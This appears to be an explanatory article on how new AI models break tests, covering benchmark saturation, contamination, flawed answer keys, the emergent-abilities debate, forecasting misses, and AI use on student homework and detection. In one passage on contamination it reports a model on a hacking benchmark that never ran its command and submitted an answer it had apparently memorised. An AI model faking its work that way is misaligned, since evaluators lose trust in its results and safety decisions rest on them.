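# When new AI models break existing tests, and how fast evaluators notice

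## How a test works and how a new model can break it

Schools, licensing bodies, employers and AI developers use tests to judge abilities that they cannot observe directly. Since about 2018, new AI models have repeatedly stopped such tests from measuring what their designers intended. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write prose or produce code on request. The best-known product built on them is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers call the most capable models at any given time frontier models.

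Some of the affected tests are for people, such as homework essays, bar exams and coding interviews. Others are for the models themselves and are usually called benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as standardized tests for AI, which researchers now create and models now solve with "clockwork regularity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark more exactly, as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly.

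### From a score to a conclusion

People usually use a test score to draw a conclusion that goes beyond the score itself. A teacher who gives an essay 80 wants to conclude that the student can write, and a developer whose new model fails a set of hacking tasks wants to conclude that the model is safe to release. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* separates what a score means from whether it justifies a particular use, two questions that such conclusions tend to combine.

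Either way the conclusion needs more than the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the relation as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $A$ a set of assumptions and $I$ the inference. Borrowing an image from the testing theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge: one failed span can bring down the inference even if all the others hold.

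The assumptions behind the essay include that the student wrote it and that someone who cannot write could not have produced it. Teachers rarely spelled out the first because it was nearly always safe. Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026), in *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, call it the basic premise on which assessment has long relied. For the hacking tasks, the developer has to assume that they are no harder than the attacks it fears and that the model had the tools a real attacker would have. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that cutting off internet access, a common precaution in such tests, weakens the second assumption. They also stress that developers use the result to make a decision. If the test misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release a model it should have held back. If the test is too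 strict, the developer restricts a harmless model and people stop trusting the test.

Many benchmark designers leave these assumptions unexamined even before a new model arrives. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. A new model can then make an assumption false without anyone changing the test. The questions and the marking stay the same, and the scores, if anything, look better than before.

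### When a person hands the work to a model

People taking a test can submit a model's work as their own, and the score then reflects the model's ability rather than theirs. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that it is more useful to focus on validity, roughly what one may infer from an assessment, than on cheating, because the practical harm of cheating is that a university can no longer certify what a student can do. The same harm occurs without any rule being broken if a course permits AI and the instructor still reads the grade as a measure of unaided skill.

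To see how the damage grows, suppose ten students would score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95 on a take-home exam if they worked unaided. The exam ranks the two students in each of the 45 possible pairs. Now suppose all ten can use a model, and each hands in the model's answers whenever those would score higher than their own.

| Model's score | Students with the model's score | Pairs the teacher can still rank | Class average |
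|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 45 | 72.5 |
| 65 | 4 | 39 | 75.5 |
| 80 | 7 | 24 | 83 |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 90.5 |
| 95 | 10 | 0 | 95 |

A model that scores 45 helps none of the students, so their scores don't change. If the model scores 80, the six students who would have done worse now get 80, the same as the student who earns an 80 without it. The teacher can tell apart only the top three students. If the model scores 95, all ten students get 95, and the teacher can't tell any of them apart.

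Suppose that the best model starts at zero and gains five points every three months. For the first two and a half years, nothing changes in the classroom. After that, the teacher loses one more pair with each gain than with the one before (one, then two, then three), so more than half of the total loss falls in the last nine months. The model improves at a constant rate, but to the teacher it looks as if something broke all at once. If the teacher watches only the class average, the students seem to be improving.

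In real classes, some students never use a model and some improve on its answers, but the same pattern appears in actual grades. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades from a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025, comparing courses by how much of their work consisted of writing and coding, the tasks that language models do best. In the courses most exposed to AI, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release and the spread of grades narrowed. The effect was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. This suggests that the rise didn't come from students learning more with AI's help, since real learning should have shown up in classroom exams too.

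The direct remedy is to supervise the test so that people cannot use a model unseen. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' response times in an online mathematics assessment on word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, and graph-based problems, which are not. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students became faster on word problems relative to graph-based ones, by 11.6% in total, while supervised students showed no detectable change. Response time is only indirect evidence of who did the work, but the difference between the two groups is hard to explain without AI use.

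*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared scores on unsupervised homework and supervised exams in three university courses. Homework scores still partly predicted exam scores in business calculus, but that link collapsed in the more advanced courses. Requiring handwritten homework made no substantial difference, which makes sense because students can copy out a model's solution by hand. The study is weaker evidence than Chirikov's about what AI changed, because it compares courses rather than the years before and after AI, and the advanced classes had only 25 to 30 students each.

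Supervision also has drawbacks. Dawson and colleagues warn that an anti-cheating technology can reduce cheating and still make a test less valid if it keeps some students from showing what they can do.

### When the model runs out of test

On a benchmark, the model is the test-taker, so there is no doubt about who did the work. The problem is a lack of headroom, the gap between the best current score on a test and the highest score that is still informative. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, was used for years to test new machine-learning techniques. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it and that researchers regard it as solved. A better model would have almost no room to score higher.

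This state is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are also near the highest level any model has reached. Using an index computed from the top five scores, they found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Models can pass the human level without saturating a benchmark, because their scores may still differ measurably. If the best models all cluster at a low score, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a new kind of model may still outperform them.

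*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a simpler rule that counts a benchmark as saturated if the best model leads the median model by less than 5% of the score range. If the five best models tie near the ceiling while ordinary models lag far behind, the benchmark is saturated under Akhtar and colleagues' definition but not under the 5% rule. The comparison among top models is the relevant one for judging whether the newest frontier model is more capable than the last.

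Why this too tends to look sudden is clearest from a formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score changes with the difference between them. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model four units below the difficulty scores about 2%. Each two-unit gain in capability then raises the score, to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The middle two gains add about 38 points each, while the first and last add about 10 each. Beyond that, further gains in capability barely raise the score.

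For simplicity, the formula treats capability as a single number, which its creators concede is false. But benchmark scores do follow roughly this shape over time, and the formula lets us define a capability jump precisely, as a rise in the best available model's capability that is large compared with the room left for scores to rise on a test. Even a modest improvement can therefore be a jump on a test where scores are already near the maximum.

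Saturation is not always bad news. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means that models can now do the task. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also treats saturation as less alarming than it seems. Saturation is more serious for rule-out tests, where developers use a low score to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. A high score on such a test does not prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the test as evidence of safety.

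### Contamination and faulty questions

Two other faults can look like saturation. One is contamination, which means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. Unlike saturation, contamination can give high scores to models that cannot do the task. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking benchmark in which a model had to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. The model wrote out a command and the output it expected, never ran the command, and then submitted the right answer, evidently because it had seen the puzzle before.

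Fresh questions of the same difficulty should distinguish a contaminated score from a genuine one, since only the contaminated score should fall, but equal difficulty is hard to arrange. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images, not to models having adapted to the old ones.

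The other fault is in the test itself, usually wrong answers in its key. Unlike the other problems, this one is there from the first day. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, observe that designers freeze a benchmark's answers at release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. These errors matter more as models improve. If the key to a 100-question test has five wrong answers, they account for at most five of the 50 misses of a model that scores 50, but may account for five of the seven misses of a model that scores 93. A test-taker who knows everything would score 95, so the second model can gain only two more points by improving.

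Wrong answer keys can also make models seem better than they are. A miss on a flawed question looks the same as a real mistake, so evaluators can easily blame the key for both. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found that frontier models of the time still failed some elementary-level word problems.

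These faults can occur together. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for a benchmark of software-engineering tasks that it had published. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent 19.1 points of room for improvement probably did not exist. OpenAI also concluded that models had trained on some of the problems and solutions, which it compared to showing students the exam and its answers beforehand.

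### Four dates and two lags

To compare cases as different as a homework essay and a coding benchmark, it helps to fix the same four dates for each:

- the release of the model that breaks the test
- the evaluator's acknowledgement that the test is broken
- a changed rule, such as moving an exam into a supervised room
- a replacement test in use

The notice lag is the time from a new model's release to the acknowledgement that it has broken the test. Until then, people rely on scores that no longer mean what they think. The response lag is the time from that acknowledgement until a rule is changed or a replacement is in use, whichever comes first. In this period people know the scores are unreliable but have no fix in place.

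The dates are not always clear. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and acknowledged the break on 23 February 2026. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the same day, which suggests that its own response lag was very short, though a recommendation doesn't mean the new test was already in use. The release date of the model that broke the test is harder to determine, because no single model did. The top score had risen gradually from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. If the break dates from the model that scored 74.9%, the notice lag was about half a year, or longer if contamination had already made the scores unreliable.

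Rules can also change gradually, one course at a time. At Princeton University, the number of scheduled take-home final exams fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). Spring 2025 was already more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

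## Early benchmarks and missed forecasts, 2018 to 2022

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is an early and well-documented case of a benchmark that new models outpaced. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English tasks into one test, released that April. A model had to judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. Its overall score was its average across the tasks. The best system the researchers tried did badly enough that they saw a need for better general-purpose models.

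Those models arrived within months. An early system scored 66.5 on GLUE, OpenAI's GPT 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, above the 87.1 that researchers had estimated for non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *SuperGLUE* and conclude that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress. The team was well placed to notice, since it included all six of GLUE's creators, along with two newcomers, and ran the leaderboard. They probably took a few weeks at most. A first version of their paper had appeared in May, which suggests that they were already building the replacement while GLUE still had a little headroom.

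They did not think that models now understood English as well as people do. GLUE came with a separate set of sentences for diagnosing specific weaknesses, on which the models scored 0.42, compared with 0.80 for humans and 0 for guessing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 critique, objects to presenting both benchmarks as general tests, since this implies that success on a handful of tasks is progress towards fully solving language understanding. So by 2019 GLUE had little room left to measure improvement, and a high score had never supported the conclusion that a model understood language in general.

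The SuperGLUE team collected about 30 task proposals, tested the promising ones on a BERT-based model and on people, and dropped those that were too easy for the model or too hard for untrained humans. At launch, humans scored 89.8 and the best model scored 71.5. The team expected this gap to be hard to close but did not predict when models would close it.

Facebook's RoBERTa, more or less BERT trained longer on more text, closed most of the gap with a score of 84.6. Google's T5 reached 89.3, according to the conference slides for *DeBERTa*, a Microsoft model. On 5 January 2021 Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2, as Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. A day later Microsoft (2021) announced that DeBERTa had passed the human baseline too, with 90.3 for several models combined. Models had taken about 20 months to pass the human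 baseline on SuperGLUE, the harder test, compared with at most 15 on GLUE.

### Plateaus and bursts across 3,765 benchmarks

GLUE and SuperGLUE could have been unusual. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, looked at 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision, using an online repository of AI results called Papers With Code. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time, which is too few to show a trend. For 654 of the others, the repository held at least one series of five or more record scores spanning at least a year. This gave 1,079 curves, which a clustering algorithm sorted by shape:

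| Shape of the record-score curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The plateaus are the basis for the finding that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation. But a plateau can also mean that the technology has stalled or that researchers have lost interest, as Ott and colleagues point out, and for most benchmarks they had no independent estimate of the highest achievable score. Instead they measured each new record as a share of all the progress so far:

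$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the new record, $R_{i-1}$ the previous one, $A$ the first result and $M$ the latest. On the SuperGLUE scores above, RoBERTa's step from 71.5 to 84.6 accounts for 63% of the total gain from BERT's 69 to DeBERTa's 89.9. Because $M$ is only the best score so far, a benchmark that everyone abandoned at 60% looks as finished as one that models have exhausted. Akhtar and colleagues' later index, which also counts clustering at the top, partly shares this problem.

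The repository is also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers and estimated that the repository contained about a third of all record results. Only 14 papers in the sample had set records, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly three fifths. Missing records affect the bursts most, because two or three small steps look like one large step when the results between them are missing. The 22% figure may therefore be too high. Still, a lot of data would have to be missing to explain 241 curves, and a long flat stretch was evidently weak reassurance for people who rely on a low score.

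### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to test whether forecasters could predict bursts of progress on benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects at levels from high school to professional exams.

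| Benchmark | Best score, 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual, June 2022 | Actual, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | about 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 86.4% |

Both 2022 results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected about 52% on MATH by 2025, and a model nearly reached that score in 2022. Yet they were optimistic by the standards of the field. Steinhardt had found their 2025 figure surprisingly high, and when his group first released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do.

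Some of the miss on MATH was bad luck with timing. Google published the record result, from a language model called Minerva with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. The forecasters also had little incentive to work hard, since the average payout was around $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

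The forecasters made their large errors on the two language-model benchmarks. They were close on a video-recognition benchmark (73.0% predicted, 75.3% actual) and slightly too high on one that tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures (70.4% predicted, 66.6% actual).

Forecasters did better the following year, after they had seen one jump. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that his own predictions for June 2023 and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were well calibrated, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. In a separate tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) initially gave a 95th percentile of 55% for the best MATH score in 2024. The actual score was already 69.6% a year before the forecast date. AI experts in the tournament did better, perhaps only because they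 had heard about Minerva in time.

One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did. The notice lag does not include this period, and a developer may already have had a model's score for half a year when it releases the model.

By the start of 2025, the best MATH score was 94.8%, the figure used to resolve Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*. The benchmark had seemed pointlessly hard, but it remained a useful test for less than four years.

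### Are the jumps real?

While these forecasts were failing, researchers were arguing about whether sudden gains are a property of the models or of the tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Plotted against model size, scores stay near chance and then rise sharply.

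Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. A flat curve can also mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 failed at deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and its developers suspected its architecture or training objective. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters.

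Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a task takes $L$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and it earns credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{score} \approx p^L$$

For a 20-step answer:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Share of answers fully right |
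|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 81.8% |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95 in equal increments of 0.05, its score rises from about 1% to about 36%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 50 questions, a model that gets 1.2% of answers right has a better-than-even chance of scoring zero, which would lead an evaluator to conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

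Schaeffer and colleagues concede that independence is unrealistic, but their experiments came out roughly as the formula predicts. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sharp rise became gradual. More test questions showed that even the smaller models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced artificial emergence in image models by counting a set of images as correct only if the model classified every one correctly.

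Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They called all-or-nothing scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appear on multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold, because a model gets no credit for the right option until it ranks that option first. When they scored another model family, LaMDA, by the probability it gave to the right option, its jumps disappeared as well.

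In Stanford HAI's article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer suggested that the result might end the worry about unpredictable new abilities. His paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that models can't have any.

### Later replies

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since updated), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci question the rescoring. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting correct digits may not measure arithmetic ability. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues drew one of their graphs on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look small.

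The jumps that remain under smooth scoring are more important. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2024), who scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer and still found abrupt gains on MMLU. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp thresholds, in both model size and the share of biographies, below which the models learned almost none of the biographical facts. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a theoretical counterexample, a retrieval task that a model with fewer than a certain number of layers cannot solve at all, regardless of how it is scored.

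Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions on any. This is weaker evidence against sharp transitions than it seems, because pooling models from many developers could blur jumps that happen at different sizes in different model families.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), again as reported by Berti and colleagues, may offer the best reconciliation. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, each model either learned the task or did not, and the chance of learning it rose smoothly with size. If the same is true of frontier models, evaluators have a problem, because a developer can't afford to train its largest model 200 times and they can test only one of the possible outcomes.

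Whether these abilities appear suddenly is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026). Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent without evidence of what changed inside the model.

### Why the jump matters either way

People who rely on a test often need the whole answer to be right. A program with 19 correct steps out of 20 may not run, and a proof with one wrong step may not earn the marks. A model with 80% accuracy per step is nearly useless for unaided 20-step work, while one with 95% accuracy succeeds more than a third of the time. All-or-nothing scoring captures that change in usefulness, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

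The smooth measure gives earlier warning. An evaluator who had tracked individual steps would have seen the model go from 16 right to 17 to 18 while the headline score was still low. MATH, which gives credit only for the final answer, shows how much this might have helped. Under the simplifying assumption that every problem takes ten independent steps, the 2021 score of 6.9% corresponds to about 77% accuracy per step, the forecast of 12.7% to 81%, and the actual score of 50.3% to 93%. Forecasters expected accuracy per step to rise by about 5 percentage points, and it rose by about 17. The scoring magnified the surprise, but on this assumption progress was still more than three times as fast as they expected.

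Smooth measures can also fail to warn of sudden gains. Wei and colleagues found that average prediction error on several BIG-Bench tasks was already falling while models' scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Berti and colleagues cite two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

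## Homework and coursework since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the school year, and teachers had almost no warning. Benchmark designers usually have some warning of a new model because they publish scores and follow leaderboards. ChatGPT was free and could write a passable essay on almost any topic.

### Blocks and reversals, 2022 to 2024

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By the end of January, Fortune (2023) was reporting that schools and colleges had been discussing academic dishonesty for weeks. The notice lag for the largest districts was therefore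 about a month.

If any rule change counts as a response, the response lag was also close to zero. But the new rule did not fix the test, because students do homework at home, often on their own phones, where a block on school networks has no effect. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was looking into a more permissive policy. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for students in March 2024, but it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Students could still have a model do their homework as easily as they could during the blocks.

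### Could teachers tell?

Schools could have kept their assignments unchanged if teachers were able to recognise a chatbot's writing. In summer 2023, researchers at the University of Reading in Britain tested whether their own colleagues could do so (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). They set up accounts for 33 invented students and submitted 63 sets of exam answers by GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The answers went to five psychology modules, alongside 1,134 submissions from real students. All the exams were take-home, with either four short answers due in two and a half hours or one essay due in eight. The researchers used a standard prompt for each format and changed nothing in GPT-4's answers except to remove reference lists.

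The markers, who did not know about the experiment, missed 94% of the 63 submissions. They flagged four and mentioned AI in only two of those. With so few submissions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%, but even 15% would be too low to protect an exam. The markers flagged none of the 17 essays, although the essay system automatically compared each one with a large database of existing texts.

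The AI answers also got higher grades than the students', by a little more than five percentage points on average, or just over half a degree classification. Only 16% of real submissions scored above the median AI grade for their module. The exception was a final-year module where the AI essays tended to score lower than the students'. Scarfe and colleagues note that this fits the idea that models of the time were weak at abstract reasoning, but they had evidence from only three essays.

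This result came despite the department's awareness of the threat. Staff had discussed it in meetings, the department had advised markers to watch for answers that seemed "too good to be true", and some markers had run their exam questions through ChatGPT themselves. Real cheating was probably even harder to spot, since a student can edit a model's answer before handing it in. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, in which case the comparison was partly between two sets of AI answers.

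### Could software tell?

OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the detector correctly identified 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" and wrongly labelled 9% of the human-written ones as AI. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and users could evade it by editing the text. OpenAI warned against using it as the main basis for a decision, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

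Suppose a teacher runs the detector on 1,000 essays, of which students had a model write 100. It catches 26 of those. It also flags 9% of the 900 honest essays, which is 81. The teacher now has 107 suspects, three quarters of them innocent, and 74 AI-written essays have passed. In general, if a share $p$ of the essays are AI-written, the detector catches a share $h$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest ones, then the chance that a flagged essay really is AI-written is

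$$\frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

With OpenAI's rates, an accusation based on the detector is more likely to be right than wrong only if AI wrote more than about 26% of the essays. The teacher doesn't know that share and was using the detector to find it out.

Better detectors improve these numbers a lot. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to collect and check student work, initially claimed that its detector caught 97% of AI-written text with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For the same 1,000 essays:

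| Detector | AI essays caught, of 100 | Honest essays flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 26 | 81 | 24% |
| 97% caught, 1% false alarms | 97 | 9 | 92% |
| 97% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 97 | about 1 | 99% |

Scarfe and colleagues report that Turnitin later conceded that real-world use was "yielding different results from our lab". Even if the false-positive rate were truly 1% and errors were independent, a student who handed in 40 honest essays over a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag.

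AI detectors wrongly flag some students' work much more often than others'. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* describes a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. The detectors classified essays by American eighth graders almost perfectly, but on average they labelled 61.3% of the non-native speakers' essays as AI-written. At that rate, a university that received 900 honest essays from such students would falsely accuse the writers of about 550.

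The same review covers two broader tests. In 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues found that fourteen detectors were right less than 80% of the time and missed about half of the AI text after it was edited or machine-paraphrased. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2026) found real improvement when they tried four detectors on 160 documents of known origin, a quarter of which were AI texts disguised as human writing. False alarms were rare, and one detector did well even on the disguised texts. They still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

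That advice makes sense even if the detector is accurate. A plagiarism checker shows the source that a student copied, so a disciplinary panel can compare the two texts. An AI detector usually has no source to show, and a student who denies the charge can do little to disprove it.

### Checking how students did the work

AI use is easier to detect when teachers can see how a piece of work was produced. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) studied a large C programming course at Purdue University, where students do their homework on a university server that saves their code each time they test it. The researchers' software, also called Argus, searches this history for signs of AI use, such as language features that the course doesn't teach, or 30 or more new lines appearing at a rate of at least 15 a minute. It combines these signs into a score. The history often contains more evidence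 than the final version, because some students remove suspicious code shortly before the deadline.

In spring 2026, staff reviewed the students with the highest scores by hand and gave them "extreme benefit of the doubt". They still flagged 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm (45.7%). Among the 150 highest scorers, they found only four cases with too little evidence to pursue. One innocent explanation was that a student had pasted in text from the assignment sheet. A conventional plagiarism checker found only two or three suspicious pairs of students per assignment, because students who use a model don't necessarily submit similar code.

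When nearly half a class uses AI, the number of true accusations becomes a bigger problem than the statistical risk of false ones. The review took three staff members about eight hours each, which is manageable, but it left the university with 267 potential misconduct cases from a single course. The method also needs a server that records students' work, and a patient student could probably evade it by retyping a model's solution slowly and in the style of the course.

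### Does coursework still predict exam scores?

Another approach is to check whether unsupervised work still ranks students in roughly the same order as a supervised exam, without trying to identify who cheated. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if the two scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The pandemic provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) used data from 18 courses at a large American university that switched from supervised to unsupervised exams halfway through spring 2020. The correlation between scores in the two halves was 0.59, compared with 0.74 in semesters when all exams took place in person, but among nine courses with the same instructors in both periods, the difference was not statistically significant. Chan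 and Ahn concluded that cheating had been either uncommon or ineffective. They suggested that a student who has not followed a course may not get far even with the textbook open. ChatGPT removed this protection, because a student can now paste in a question without understanding it.

Some unsupervised tests had failed before students relied much on chatbots. In the course described in *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023), students averaged 83% on online exams and 54% on campus. On five problems that appeared in both settings, they scored 39 percentage points lower in the supervised final. Solution websites were the likely cause, since the researchers could find answers there to nine of the ten questions on the last online exam within about a minute each. When students rated what they used for homework from 0 to 100, the internet averaged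 50 and AI averaged 17.

The most publicised case since then happened at Brown University in spring 2026. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, gave his first take-home midterm, a closed-book exam that he had designed to take two hours, and allowed students eleven. Enrolment rose from the usual 30 or so to 86 after he announced the format. The average score was 96, compared with 65 to 80 on earlier midterms that he considered easier. Many students had proved one result by the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced when he gave it the problem. He announced that the final would be supervised and that he would void the midterm if the two sets of grades did not roughly match. Twenty-seven students, most with perfect midterm scores, then dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final.

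*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* analyzes those 59 pairs of scores. A lower average on the final proves little by itself, since the final may have been harder or the students more nervous. But in that case, students who did better on the midterm should still have tended to do better on the final, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7 in the researchers' models. The actual correlation was 0.06, which was indistinguishable from the correlations the researchers got by randomly shuffling the final scores among the students. This test would have detected a correlation of the expected strength more than 90% of the time.

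So the midterm scores were almost useless for predicting who would do well on the final. Widespread AI use would explain this, but so would a final that tested quite different knowledge. Nobody can tell from the scores which explanation is right, or whether any particular student cheated. Serrano needed less proof to void the midterm than to charge a student with misconduct, because he only had to judge whether the exam was valid.

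For ordinary homework the evidence is less clear. In the 2025 mathematics courses that Wang and colleagues studied, homework averages ranged from 91 to nearly 100, while averages on the supervised finals ranged from 49 to 79. The correlations between homework and final were 0.41 and 0.55 in business calculus, and 0.27 and 0.39 in the most advanced course. They call this drop a collapse, but in a class of 28 students, an observed correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. In linear algebra the correlation varied between classes from −0.18 to 0.52. When nearly everyone scores close to 100 on homework, the few points that separate students are mostly noise, so a weak correlation is expected. The homework still fails as a test, but Wang and colleagues can't tell how much of the failure is due to AI, because they had no data from before 2022.

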